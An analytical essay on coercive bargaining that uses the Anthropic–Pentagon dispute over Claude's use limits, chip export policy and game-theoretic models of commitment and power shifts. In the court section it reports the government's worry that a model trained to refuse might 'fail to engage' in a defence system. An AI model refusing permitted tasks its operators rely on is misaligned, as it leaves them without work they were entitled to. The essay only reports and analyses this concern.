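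But the two threats were believable under different conditions. Excluding Claude would do the Pentagon little harm only if it could replace Claude, while compelling Anthropic to supply it would be worth a legal fight only if the Pentagon could not. Hegseth said he had many other vendors. Michael told CBS News that no company would remove software already in use until the department had an alternative. From these statements, Anthropic could infer that the Pentagon could replace Claude, but not quickly. By the Friday of the deadline, the administration had apparently dropped the threat to compel supply, according to the legal site Lawfare.

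The contract alone gave the Pentagon little leverage, because it was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Hegseth made refusal at least ten times as expensive by threatening the company's business with other customers.

A threat also has to leave the other side better off if it gives in. Let *F* be the loss from the penalties, *p* the chance of suffering them after refusing, and *q* the chance of suffering them after accepting. Giving in makes sense only if

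(*p* − *q*)*F* > *D*

where *D* is what the company would lose by dropping its limits. With a possible loss of $3 billion and chances of 90% and 10%, accepting the terms saves $2.4 billion on average. If the chance of punishment after accepting is 70%, it saves only $0.6 billion.

Hegseth's ultimatum implied that *q* was low. But in court, government lawyers argued that the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have spared the company. The lawyers made this argument months later, so it is poor evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February, but it gives the next supplier facing such an ultimatum a reason to ask what it would gain by complying.

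### The ban and the unfinished deal

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 74 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. The Pentagon therefore never had to decide whether to extend the deadline. A little over an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic and called the decision final.

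The ban was strong evidence that the administration would rather lose Claude than accept the two limits. The administration also had a replacement in view, since OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The phase-out fits less well with the stated reason for the ban, because officials who feared sabotage would have wanted Claude removed at once. Keeping it temporarily is what they would have done if they relied on it and needed time to find a substitute.

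Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei updated contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here." The press reported that a clause on analyzing bulk data was among the sticking points. Amodei worried that an agency might obtain each piece of data lawfully and still build a detailed picture of someone's life, and such a clause would have addressed this directly. No deal followed, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

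Anthropic could infer from the email that Hegseth's final decision had not ended the bargaining, and that Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, thought better wording might solve the problem. Michael thanked Amodei for being fast, so he could see that Anthropic was still drafting after the ban. Neither side had necessarily moved its limit, because the draft might have satisfied both. But the ban had made signing harder, because Anthropic would have seemed to surrender and the Pentagon would have had to explain why it was buying from a company it had just called a danger.

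The formal penalty was narrower than the one Hegseth had announced. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. In court, the government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the wider boycott. Before this was settled, contractors had already reacted, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with their fears. A threat can therefore do damage even when the person making it lacks the power to carry it out fully.

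### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a contract that lets the department use its system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. Anthropic had refused essentially the same permission. OpenAI relied on technical controls to enforce its own limits. It provides its models only through the cloud, behind safety software that it runs, and keeps them off devices in the field, where someone might use them in autonomous lethal weapons. It can also update its classifiers, programs that screen how people use the model. The company argues that these controls let it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines.

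OpenAI (2026) claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's, and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Amodei called the agreement's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published. Both companies had a stake in the dispute, since OpenAI had just won the business that Anthropic was losing.

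Anthropic's contract had a written ban but gave the company no way to detect a breach, while OpenAI's gave a broad permission but let the company watch for certain uses. Which contract protects more depends on whether the software can recognise surveillance when an agency splits it into many ordinary-looking requests. It also depends on what happens if OpenAI blocks a use that the Pentagon considers lawful, because the broad permission would then favour the Pentagon.

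Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and his January memo applied the same demand to all AI suppliers. The other suppliers' acceptance left the Pentagon better off if it failed to reach a deal with Anthropic. It was weaker evidence about what Anthropic would accept, because a supplier will sign more readily if it cares less about a limit or thinks it can protect the limit by other means.

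### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious changes, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious changes, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
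| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Judge Lin had suspended the ban and the first designation in March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, which violated its right to due process. Section 3252 concerns covert acts such as sabotage, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms was not such an act. The department's intelligence under secretary should have written the required risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract, and dated it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

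Lin also examined whether officials had acted as if they believed their warning. The government first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. After Anthropic gave evidence that it could not reach a model once the military had deployed it, government lawyers cited the risk of a tampered update instead. Lin considered the threat to compel supply, Michael's email and later talks about using Mythos to be evidence against a real fear of sabotage. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

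The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having a court manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk under the statute. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates the product by deliberately training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. Katsas accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions", RedState reported.

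The majority also let Hegseth make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority doubted that the designation had done much extra harm to a company whose valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion. It also held that a chance to respond after the designation satisfied due process, because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly.

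The two courts disagreed about what the continuing negotiations meant. In the majority's view, the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, kept bargaining after the company's public statements, and acted only when Anthropic refused an essential term. Lin thought that a department that really feared sabotage would not have kept trying to sign a contract. Michael's email of 4 March is the hardest evidence for the government to explain. A department that objected only to the two limits could consistently sign a contract without them, but the department's lawyers in California had said that its fears did not depend on the contract.

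Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force despite Anthropic's victory in California, as National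 Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains, and contractors must keep Claude out of the defence work that the designation covers.

### How a firm limit can make a supplier unreliable

A refusal may do the most harm when a military customer most wants an exception to a use limit. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports Katsas's reasoning that because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its restrictions through training, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". The evidence that Anthropic would enforce its limits therefore also gave the Pentagon a reason to buy elsewhere.

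A supplier's limits become harder for a customer to tolerate as the alternatives improve. Suppose Claude is worth $300 million a year more to the Pentagon than the next-best model, and one refusal at the wrong moment would cost the Pentagon $20 billion. On average, the Pentagon then gains by excluding Claude if the chance of such a refusal is above 1.5% a year. If a competitor's model narrows Claude's advantage to $50 million, that threshold falls to 0.25%.

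There is only modest evidence for this worry. The refusals the government cited most involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model before the military uses it. Testing cannot cover everything, though, and a model trained to follow broad principles might refuse a task that no contract forbids. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But this is a reason to be cautious about every supplier's models. In California, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box AI.

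The majority's reasoning could also apply to suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI agreed to use for all lawful purposes, but it runs and updates software meant to enforce its red lines, which could count as manipulation in the majority's sense. National Law Review warns that the government could even designate a software provider because it can cut off customers who do not pay. Suppliers may respond by setting fewer limits, or by saying less about the ones they build into their models. Saying less would make it harder for the military to predict when a model will refuse.

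### Both limits were real

Anthropic kept its two limits through a government-wide ban and the possible loss of billions of dollars. The Pentagon ordered the removal of the only AI model on its classified networks rather than accept them. Each side had told the truth about what it would refuse, but neither the Pentagon's threat nor Anthropic's refusal changed the other's position in time. Even if each had been certain of the other's sincerity, they would still have needed wording that both could sign, and they apparently came close to it only after the ban.

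This one dispute cannot show how often AI companies or governments bluff. If Anthropic had quietly dropped the two limits in December, or the Pentagon had quietly renewed the old terms, there would have been no ultimatum or lawsuit, and outsiders would probably never have learned that either side had given way.

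## What if the other side keeps asking for a little more?

The Pentagon openly asked Anthropic to give up its limits all at once, so Anthropic knew what it was refusing. A partner can also ask for small exceptions one at a time. Suppose a developer lets a government agency test its models before release. The agency asks for an extra week, then the test logs, then some of the training records. Granting each request costs the developer $2 million, while refusing would start a dispute that costs $5 million. Each request is worth granting on its own, but after ten of them the developer has spent $20 million to avoid a $5 million dispute.

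Schelling (1966), in *The Art of Commitment*, called repeated small demands "salami tactics" and supposed that a child had invented them. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little, and soon the parents are shouting at the child not to swim out of sight.

### Counting requests that have not come yet

If one refusal would end the requests for good, the developer should refuse the first if it expects at least three, because granting three would cost $6 million and refusing costs $5 million. The developer rarely knows how many requests will come. If each request it grants has a probability *q* of leading to another, the expected cost of granting them all is 2/(1 − *q*) million dollars, which is more than $5 million when *q* is above 60%. If a refusal would stop the requests only half the time, *q* has to be above 80% to justify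 refusing.

The longer a developer waits to refuse, the less it saves. If it knows ten requests are coming, it saves $15 million by refusing the first but only $1 million by refusing the eighth. By the ninth, refusing no longer saves money, so the developer might as well grant the last two.

But when the developer is unsure what the agency wants, granting the first request can be better than refusing it. Suppose the agency will either stop after one request or make ten. Granting the first and refusing any second request costs the developer $2 million if the agency stops and $7 million if it doesn't. On average, this costs less than refusing immediately, as long as the chance of further requests is below 60%. If the agency had said the first request would be its last, a second one also gives the developer a clear reason to refuse.

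This plan works only if refusing later costs no more than refusing now. If granting the first request raised the cost of a quarrel to $20 million, the developer would grant the other nine too. In that case, it should refuse the first request if it sees more than a 17% chance that the agency will keep asking.

Some historical evidence also counts against refusing everything for the sake of reputation. Treisman (2004) argues that selective concessions apparently slowed the break-up of the British Empire, while Habsburg Spain hastened its decline by fighting for its reputation however great the losses. Two empires are a small sample, but they show that a party can choose which requests to resist.

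### Why vague lines are hard to hold

According to Schelling, most commitments are unclear in their details, and nobody reacts to the very smallest breaches. The other side can therefore test a limit with a small breach and call it a mistake if anyone objects. If nobody does, the breach becomes a precedent for a larger one. This tactic works best when no clear line separates minor breaches from serious ones, because then no single step seems to call for a reaction.

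A use limit such as "no large-scale surveillance" is hard to defend against gradual increases. A customer could analyse 1,000 people's records, then 5,000, then 50,000, and at each stage the provider would have to argue that this increase was the one that mattered. "No records of anyone who is not named in a warrant" is easier to defend because the first breach is unmistakable. The provider can object without seeming to quarrel over a detail, and the customer cannot plausibly claim to have misunderstood.

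If a limit is precise, the other side can go right up to it. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market to stay within the performance limits that the United States set in 2023. For a party that can't define its limits exactly, Schelling suggests getting a reputation for sometimes reacting when it doesn't have to. Small trespasses are less attractive if one of them might set off a large response. In a commercial agreement, though, an unpredictable partner also worries customers who intend to follow the rules.

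*Salami Tactics* (2021) defines the method more narrowly, as the repeated use of limited *faits accomplis*, changes that one side makes without the other's consent. For example, a tenant might start using a cluster for a new purpose without telling the owner. The owner then has to start the quarrel, even though the tenant changed the terms. The article's model predicts that states will use the method most when the rival would lose a lot by retaliating, when the step is easy to take and hard to reverse, when the rival doesn't fear further steps, and when further gains are possible. The article also cites Dan Altman's finding that, since the First World War, states have gained territory by *fait accompli* about nine times as often as by threats.

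A provider can change some of these conditions through the contract. Monthly usage reports make it easier to catch a small breach early. A fixed fee for each breach lets the provider respond with an invoice instead of threatening to end the lease.

### When a concession strengthens the other side

An extra week of testing gives an agency little power to insist on its next request. More chips do strengthen a company's position, because it can use them to train better models, earn more from those models and hold out longer in a dispute. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) studies where demands end when each concession makes the side receiving it stronger.

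In his model, two states divide territory. Each round, one of them announces a new division and the other either accepts it or starts a war in which the winner takes everything. A state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round.

The same calculation works for two companies that each own half of a set of data centres. Suppose the data centres yield $1 billion a year and a year's delay reduces the value of any gain by 10%, so the whole set is worth $10 billion. Suppose also that either company can spend $2 billion to fight in court for full ownership, and that its chance of winning equals its share.

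If one company demands another 2% of the capacity, its partner can go to court with a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = $3 billion. Or it can accept, earn $0.48 billion this year, and still go to court next year with a 48% chance of winning. Accepting is also worth 0.48 + 0.9 × (4.8 − 2) = $3 billion, so the partner accepts. The same reasoning applies each following year, and after 25 years the partner has nothing left.

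With these proportional odds, the largest demand that the weaker side will accept each round is

*c*(1 − *δ*)²

where *c* is its cost of fighting, measured in years of total output, and *δ* is the share of a gain that survives a year's delay. If the court case cost $4 billion, the company could demand 4% a year. If both sides were more patient, with *δ* at 0.95, it could demand only 0.5%. Looking ahead doesn't save the weaker company, because it already foresees every later demand and still loses nothing by accepting this one.

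The outcome changes when compute has less effect on the odds. Suppose each extra percentage point of capacity adds only a fifth of a point to a company's chance of winning in court. The first demand can be larger, about 7%, because the partner loses less bargaining power by conceding. But later demands shrink, and they stop when the partner has 25% left. At that point, keeping its share forever and going to court with a 45% chance of winning are both worth $2.5 billion to the partner, so it won't give up any more. If compute has a more than proportional effect on the odds, the company that starts far enough ahead ends up with everything or nearly everything.

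Concessions may also stop if they can only be made in large pieces. Fearon notes that a patient state may fight rather than make even the smallest possible concession. Suppose the original proportional odds apply and capacity can change hands only in blocks of 10%. The weaker company concedes blocks until it has 30%, then goes to court rather than drop to 20%, where it would be too weak to refuse a demand for the rest. A company that expects repeated requests may therefore do better to offer whole buildings than individual racks of machines. However, a single large concession can shift power so sharply that the stronger side cannot credibly promise to ask for no more.

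### Renting compute and selling chips

If a party pays once to be left alone, the other side can take the payment and repeat the threat. Schwarz and Sonin show in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (2004, published 2008) that a steady flow of payments can work when a lump sum doesn't. The side making the threat loses all later payments if it carries the threat out, so each month it has a reason to wait.

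The flow of payments can keep the peace even if it makes the recipient stronger. In one of the paper's examples, a war would bring the aggressor 1 unit a year if it had received nothing so far. Payments raise that figure by less and less, and it never exceeds 2. The weaker side can start with small payments and raise them gradually towards about 1.62 units a year, where the aggressor gains as much from the payments as it would from war.

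This result assumes that each extra dollar matters equally to both sides. In another example, every unit paid raises the aggressor's gain from war by a full unit, and each payment hurts the weaker side more than the last. No series of payments keeps the peace, because the weaker side would rather fight early than face the later payments. A small cloud company that has to give a large customer ever bigger discounts could likewise prefer an early dispute to the later discounts.

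Renting compute is a flow of this kind, while selling chips is closer to a lump sum. Suppose a customer gains $30 million a month from a cluster if it respects a use limit, and could gain a one-time $200 million by breaking the limit. If the customer owns the chips, it can break the limit and keep using them. If it rents them and the provider would end the lease on discovering a breach, it would lose $720 million with 24 months left, so it keeps to the limit. With six months left, it would lose only $180 million and has reason to cheat, unless it hopes to renew.

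A customer that trains a model on rented chips and copies the weights to its own machines keeps the model when the lease ends. A provider therefore has more leverage over a customer that rents chips to serve users every day than over one that rents them for a single training run.

Schwarz and Sonin found that a party can also gain by splitting a large threat into smaller ones. Suppose a cluster's owner wants an extra $20 million from its tenant but would lose $500 million if the lease ended. The tenant won't believe a threat to end the lease. But the owner could threaten a step, such as a public accusation, that has a 2% chance of ending it. The expected loss is $10 million and the potential gain is about $20 million, so the threat is believable if the tenant would pay once the owner took that step. For the same reason, a provider that can slightly slow a customer's service has more leverage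 than one that can only switch it off.

### "This is the last thing we will ask"

A demand limit is a form of assurance, a promise not to punish the other side or demand more if it complies. But the parties whose threats are most believable often give the least believable assurances, because they keep the same power after the other side complies.

Strong states that use this kind of pressure get what they demand only about a third of the time, according to the publisher's summary of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion*. The summary attributes this to the target's fear that it will be punished even if it complies. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) attributes it instead to the target's concern for its reputation. A weak state that is known to give in invites more demands, so it may resist even a threat it fully believes. The stronger state could compensate it with a side payment or a smaller demand,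 but its strength makes it harder to judge how much compensation is needed.

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) think the target's reasoning can be simpler. A target that expects intolerable demands whatever it does gains nothing by giving in and may as well keep what it has for now. They tested part of this argument in a March 2018 survey experiment on 1,028 Americans.

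Participants imagined advising the US government in 2025. China was demanding that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers under the name Senkaku, and was promising peaceful relations afterwards. Some participants read that the United States had the stronger forces in the region, and others that China did. Some also read that China had kept a 2020 deal with Vietnam over other islands, while others read that it had pressed Vietnam for more. Participants rated whether China would carry out its threat if refused, and whether it would leave US forces alone if it got the islands, both from 0 to 4. They also chose one of four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. The averages were:

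| | US stronger | China stronger | China pressed Vietnam for more | China kept the Vietnam deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the threat | 1.78 | 2.18 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| Belief in the assurance | 1.99 | 1.81 | 1.72 | 2.06 |
| Willingness to resist | 1.82 | 1.64 | 1.89 | 1.60 |

Greater strength made China's threat more believable and its assurance less so. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by almost twice as much as strength lowered it, without weakening the threat. Cebul and colleagues estimate that this record made people about 13% less willing to resist. Strength also reduced resistance overall, because it raised belief in the threat more than it lowered belief in the assurance.

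These effects are small. Whether China had kept its earlier deal accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how much participants believed the assurance. The participants were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, and they came with their own opinions of China. But they had read about only one earlier deal, and a longer record might have persuaded them more.

A company that doubts a government will stick to its stated limit on demands should look at what happened to other companies after they complied. If the government demanded more from them within months, another promise adds little assurance. If it had the power and a reason to ask them for more but didn't, that is better evidence than the promise.

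The party making the request can also make asking again more expensive for itself. In the earlier example, the agency could agree to pay the developer $3 million for every further request. Granting each request would cost the developer only $2 million, so the developer would gain even if the agency broke its word.

### Starting small

Small steps can also help two parties that don't yet trust each other. A supplier can deliver a few thousand chips, see whether the buyer keeps its promises, and then deliver more, instead of delivering 100,000 at once. In the economist Joel Watson's 1999 model of such partnerships, the partners begin with low stakes because each is unsure of the other's motives, and they raise the stakes as the relationship survives.

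A supplier can learn more from a buyer's good behaviour when the stakes grow slowly. Suppose a dishonest buyer could make $100 million by illegally reselling its first batch of chips, or $10 million by using it as agreed. The buyer values later gains 20% less because it may lose its chance if it waits. If the next batch is 10% larger, using the first batch as agreed and reselling the second is worth 10 + 0.8 × 110 = $98 million, so the buyer resells the first batch and gives itself away while little is at stake. If the next batch is twice as large, waiting is worth $170 million, so the buyer behaves well for now and the supplier learns nothing from it.

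The last batch is the most dangerous, because the buyer has no later batch to lose. If it is also the largest, a dishonest buyer has a strong reason to behave until it arrives. A supplier can make the last batch small, or keep control of something the buyer will still need, such as repairs or software updates.

Cooperation in small steps may also stop too early. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. Each gains from the other's cooperation but is made worse off by its own. Since neither can take anything back, a player can punish the other for stopping only by stopping too. In the best symmetric equilibrium, cooperation rises gradually and, when payoffs change smoothly, levels off below the most efficient level, however patient the players are. Near the efficient level, they have little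 left to gain together, so the threat to stop is too weak to make either take the next step. Two governments that exchange irreversible concessions, such as revealing where their data centres are and opening them to inspectors, could get stuck before reaching the arrangement both would prefer.

### US limits on chips for China and the Gulf

US policy on AI chips changed many times in 2025 and 2026. Nvidia and its customers may have worn down the limits by asking for one exception after another, or the government may have changed its policy deliberately. If the requests wore down the limits, most changes should be small and in the same direction, and officials should be unhappy with their combined effect. Deliberate changes are more likely to be public, come with terms, and sometimes reverse direction.

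| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The government drops a Biden-era rule meant to cover Chinese access to chips abroad | Looser |
| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to pay 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China for licences | Looser |
| November 2025 | The government approves chips for two Gulf companies | Looser |
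| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the H200 to China | Looser |
| May 2026 | The government restricts supplies to Chinese companies' Asian subsidiaries | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Oracle reportedly cancels a lease to Tencent after officials object | Tighter |

The approvals for sales to China look mostly like deliberate policy. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the government had imposed a licence requirement on its H20 chip without warning in April 2025, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars on stock it could no longer sell. Four months later, the government let Nvidia sell the chip in return for a share of the revenue. The H200, which Trump approved in December, was a large step up, with more than six times the H20's performance by the measure that US export rules use. Trump announced the decision publicly, asked for 25% of the proceeds and excluded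 Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

The Commerce Department then set conditions in a January 2026 rule. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, exporters have to show that American customers won't face shortages, and a chip's sales to China can't exceed half its sales in the United States. These conditions are precise, but the cap on sales to China rises whenever Nvidia sells more in the United States.

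The approvals look more like erosion of the limit if officials justify each one by saying the chip is no longer the best. Nvidia keeps releasing better chips, so a limit of "one generation behind" rises without anyone asking for an exception. The government also earns money from each sale, which gives it a reason to approve the next one.

The US government seems to have released chips to the Gulf in stages. In May 2025, the press reported a preliminary agreement under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. In November, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi company, provided both met security and reporting conditions. If G42 next received the full 100,000 a year, its allocation would nearly triple. Good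 behaviour with the first batch would then be weak evidence that G42 would keep to the terms later, because even a buyer that meant to divert chips would want to wait for the larger batch.

Leases to Chinese companies fit the erosion reading better. In December 2025, the Russian trade site ServerNews summarised a Financial Times report that the Chinese company Tencent was using Nvidia's B200 chips near Osaka. A Japanese company, Datasection, owned the chips and had reserved most of its first 15,000 for Tencent for three years. It was also preparing a site in Sydney with tens of thousands of newer chips. Datasection said that the Commerce Department had approved the use of the chips, so by its account officials knew about the arrangement.

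Tencent's next lease was much larger. Tencent agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle in several Southeast Asian data centres for five years, for an estimated $7 billion, with about 30% due upfront, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026). The full price comes to about $1.60 per chip per hour. On 4 November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled the lease after US officials raised concerns. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither company commented (*Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*, 2026).

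Such leases broke no existing rule, as The Insider, a Russian news site, noted in its account of the report. The pattern resembles Schelling's description of a vague commitment, in which the steps grow until one provokes a reaction that nobody could have predicted exactly. But it isn't a pure case of salami tactics, because the government had itself dropped the rule on foreign data centres in 2025, and the jump from 15,000 chips to 100,000 was too large to pass unnoticed.

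American pressure may be only part of the explanation. Senior officials from Guangdong, the province where Tencent is based, had visited the company and asked it to support Chinese chips. Tencent may therefore have had less reason to fight for the lease than might be expected of a company its size.

The officials' objection to a lease is also odd because they had already allowed outright sales. Once the H200s are in China, the United States can't switch them off, but it apparently ended a five-year lease by talking to one company. If officials wanted to keep leverage over Chinese developers, they should have preferred renting, unless the leased chips were much better than the H200. Nobody has said which chips Oracle would have provided. Stopping the lease also made renting from American companies less attractive to Chinese customers, who now have more reason to buy their own chips.

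Other Chinese companies cannot tell where the limit is. ByteDance and Alibaba still have large contracts with American providers, Infobae reports, and Oracle runs several data centres in Malaysia for ByteDance. The day before the news of the cancellation, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their capacity to non-Chinese companies. But Nvidia set this limit, and the government could still object to a lease that complies with it. ByteDance would learn more from a published rule on leasing than from the survival of its contracts so far, since Tencent's earlier lease near Osaka had also gone ahead.

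## Can a promise of restraint last if the agreement itself shifts power?

A government that receives advanced chips can sincerely promise not to use its new strength against the country that supplied them. A year later it will have trained models on those chips, and it may be able to demand better terms than it accepted. The supplier can foresee this when it signs, so it has to consider whether its partner would keep the promise from a stronger position, which it can't infer from the partner's honesty today.

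### Fear of a worse peace

Fearon analysed this problem for two states, one of which is about to gain power relative to the other. Both would prefer a lasting settlement to war. But once the rising state is stronger, it can demand more, and the declining state will concede rather than fight at worse odds. The declining state may therefore attack now to avoid those concessions, even if it doesn't expect its rival ever to attack. More openness wouldn't help, since both sides in the model already know each other's aims and strength.

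Before the First World War, German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russian leaders might have wished to promise never to press so hard in the Balkans that they endangered Austria-Hungary. But Austria could not have held a stronger Russia to that promise, so there was little point in proposing it. Fearon doubts that fear of Russia's growing army caused the war by itself, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

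The declining side has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no reason to fight this year.

### How large a shift breaks the deal

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how much power has to shift before no agreement can hold. Suppose two governments share a set of data centres that yields $5 billion a year. If money next year is worth 95% as much as money now, the stream is worth $100 billion today. Either government could break up the partnership and keep what it can secure by force or by leaving. The older partner could secure $55 billion this way and the newer one $35 billion, so the surplus from staying together is $10 billion.

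Now suppose the partnership gives chips and experience to the newer government, which by next year could secure $60 billion. To keep the older partner from leaving today, the newer government has to offer at least $55 billion. It can hand over all of this year's $5 billion and promise a share of what comes later, but next year it won't settle for less than the $60 billion it could take. That leaves at most $40 billion for the older partner, worth $38 billion today. The best credible offer is therefore $43 billion, and the older partner leaves.

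If the newer government could secure only $40 billion next year, it could credibly offer 5 + 0.95 × 60 = $62 billion, which is more than enough.

For the general condition, let *B* be the total value, *M*₁ and *M*₂ what the rising and declining sides can secure today, *M*₁′ what the rising side can secure next period, and *δ* the value today of a dollar next period. The rising side can offer today's output plus *δ*(*B* − *M*₁′). Today's output plus *δB* is simply *B*, so the offer comes to *B* − *δM*₁′. Agreement fails if this is less than *M*₂, which is the same as

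*δM*₁′ − *M*₁ > *B* − (*M*₁ + *M*₂)

The left side is the rise in what the growing party can secure, discounted to today, and the right side is the surplus. In the example, the rise is 0.95 × 60 − 35 = $22 billion and the surplus is $10 billion, so agreement fails. If the newer government could secure only $40 billion next year, the rise would be $3 billion and agreement would be possible. Agreement is possible up to about $47 billion.

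The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the newer government gains the same $25 billion in equal steps over six years, while the older partner's position weakens by the same amount. The newer government could then hand over the full $5 billion in each of those years and take only its $60 billion share afterwards. The older partner would stay, because this offer is worth about $55.9 billion to it. If the shift took five years, the same offer would be worth $53.6 billion, and the older partner would leave.

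Powell finds the same mechanism in two other situations. When attacking first is a large advantage, a side that keeps talking gives the other a chance to strike, so the decision to negotiate shifts power. A concession can also shift power suddenly. In Fearon's model of repeated demands, the weaker side gives up territory slice by slice and never fights, but Powell shows that this depends on each slice shifting power only slightly. If one slice contains a mountain pass that sharply changes the odds of winning, the weaker side may fight to keep it.

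The more destructive a fight would be, the bigger the jump has to be. If both sides are patient and fighting destroys 10% of what they are fighting over, a jump of about 11 percentage points in the odds is enough. If it destroys 20%, the jump has to be 25 points. In a compute deal, the mountain pass might correspond to the delivery that first lets a partner train a leading model without help. A supplier could sensibly agree to many smaller deliveries and still refuse that one.

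### Promising not to use an AI advantage

Patell and Guest consider an extreme shift, in which the United States develops far more capable AI than its rivals. It might then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way in every area and keep that position indefinitely. They are unsure that technology will ever allow this, but a rival that believed it was possible might attack first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems make such an attack a significant risk. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would never use its advantage to threaten another country's survival, a strategy they call "restraint".

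They identify two main difficulties. The *power shift problem* is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country once AI has transformed its economy. The *type shift problem* is that the people making the promise may leave office, or may change their minds once domination becomes possible. Even a rival that correctly judges American intentions today could therefore be in danger later.

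Their appendices model this as a game. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and state B cannot tell which. A sends a signal, and B then either attacks or waits. If B waits, A gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Suppose that each side loses 20 in an early war. Suppose also that if A exploits the advantage, B loses 100, while A gains 50 if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained.

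A payment that A makes regardless of what it does later proves as little about its restraint as the audit fee did in the earlier chip lease. A restrained A would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive A would pay up to 70, because it also hopes to gain the 50.

A penalty that A incurs only if it exploits its advantage can work. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive A holds back. B still doesn't know which kind of government it faces, but it is safe with either. The penalty would let B tell them apart only if it is at least 70 and an aggressive government would rather fight an early war than leave its advantage unused.

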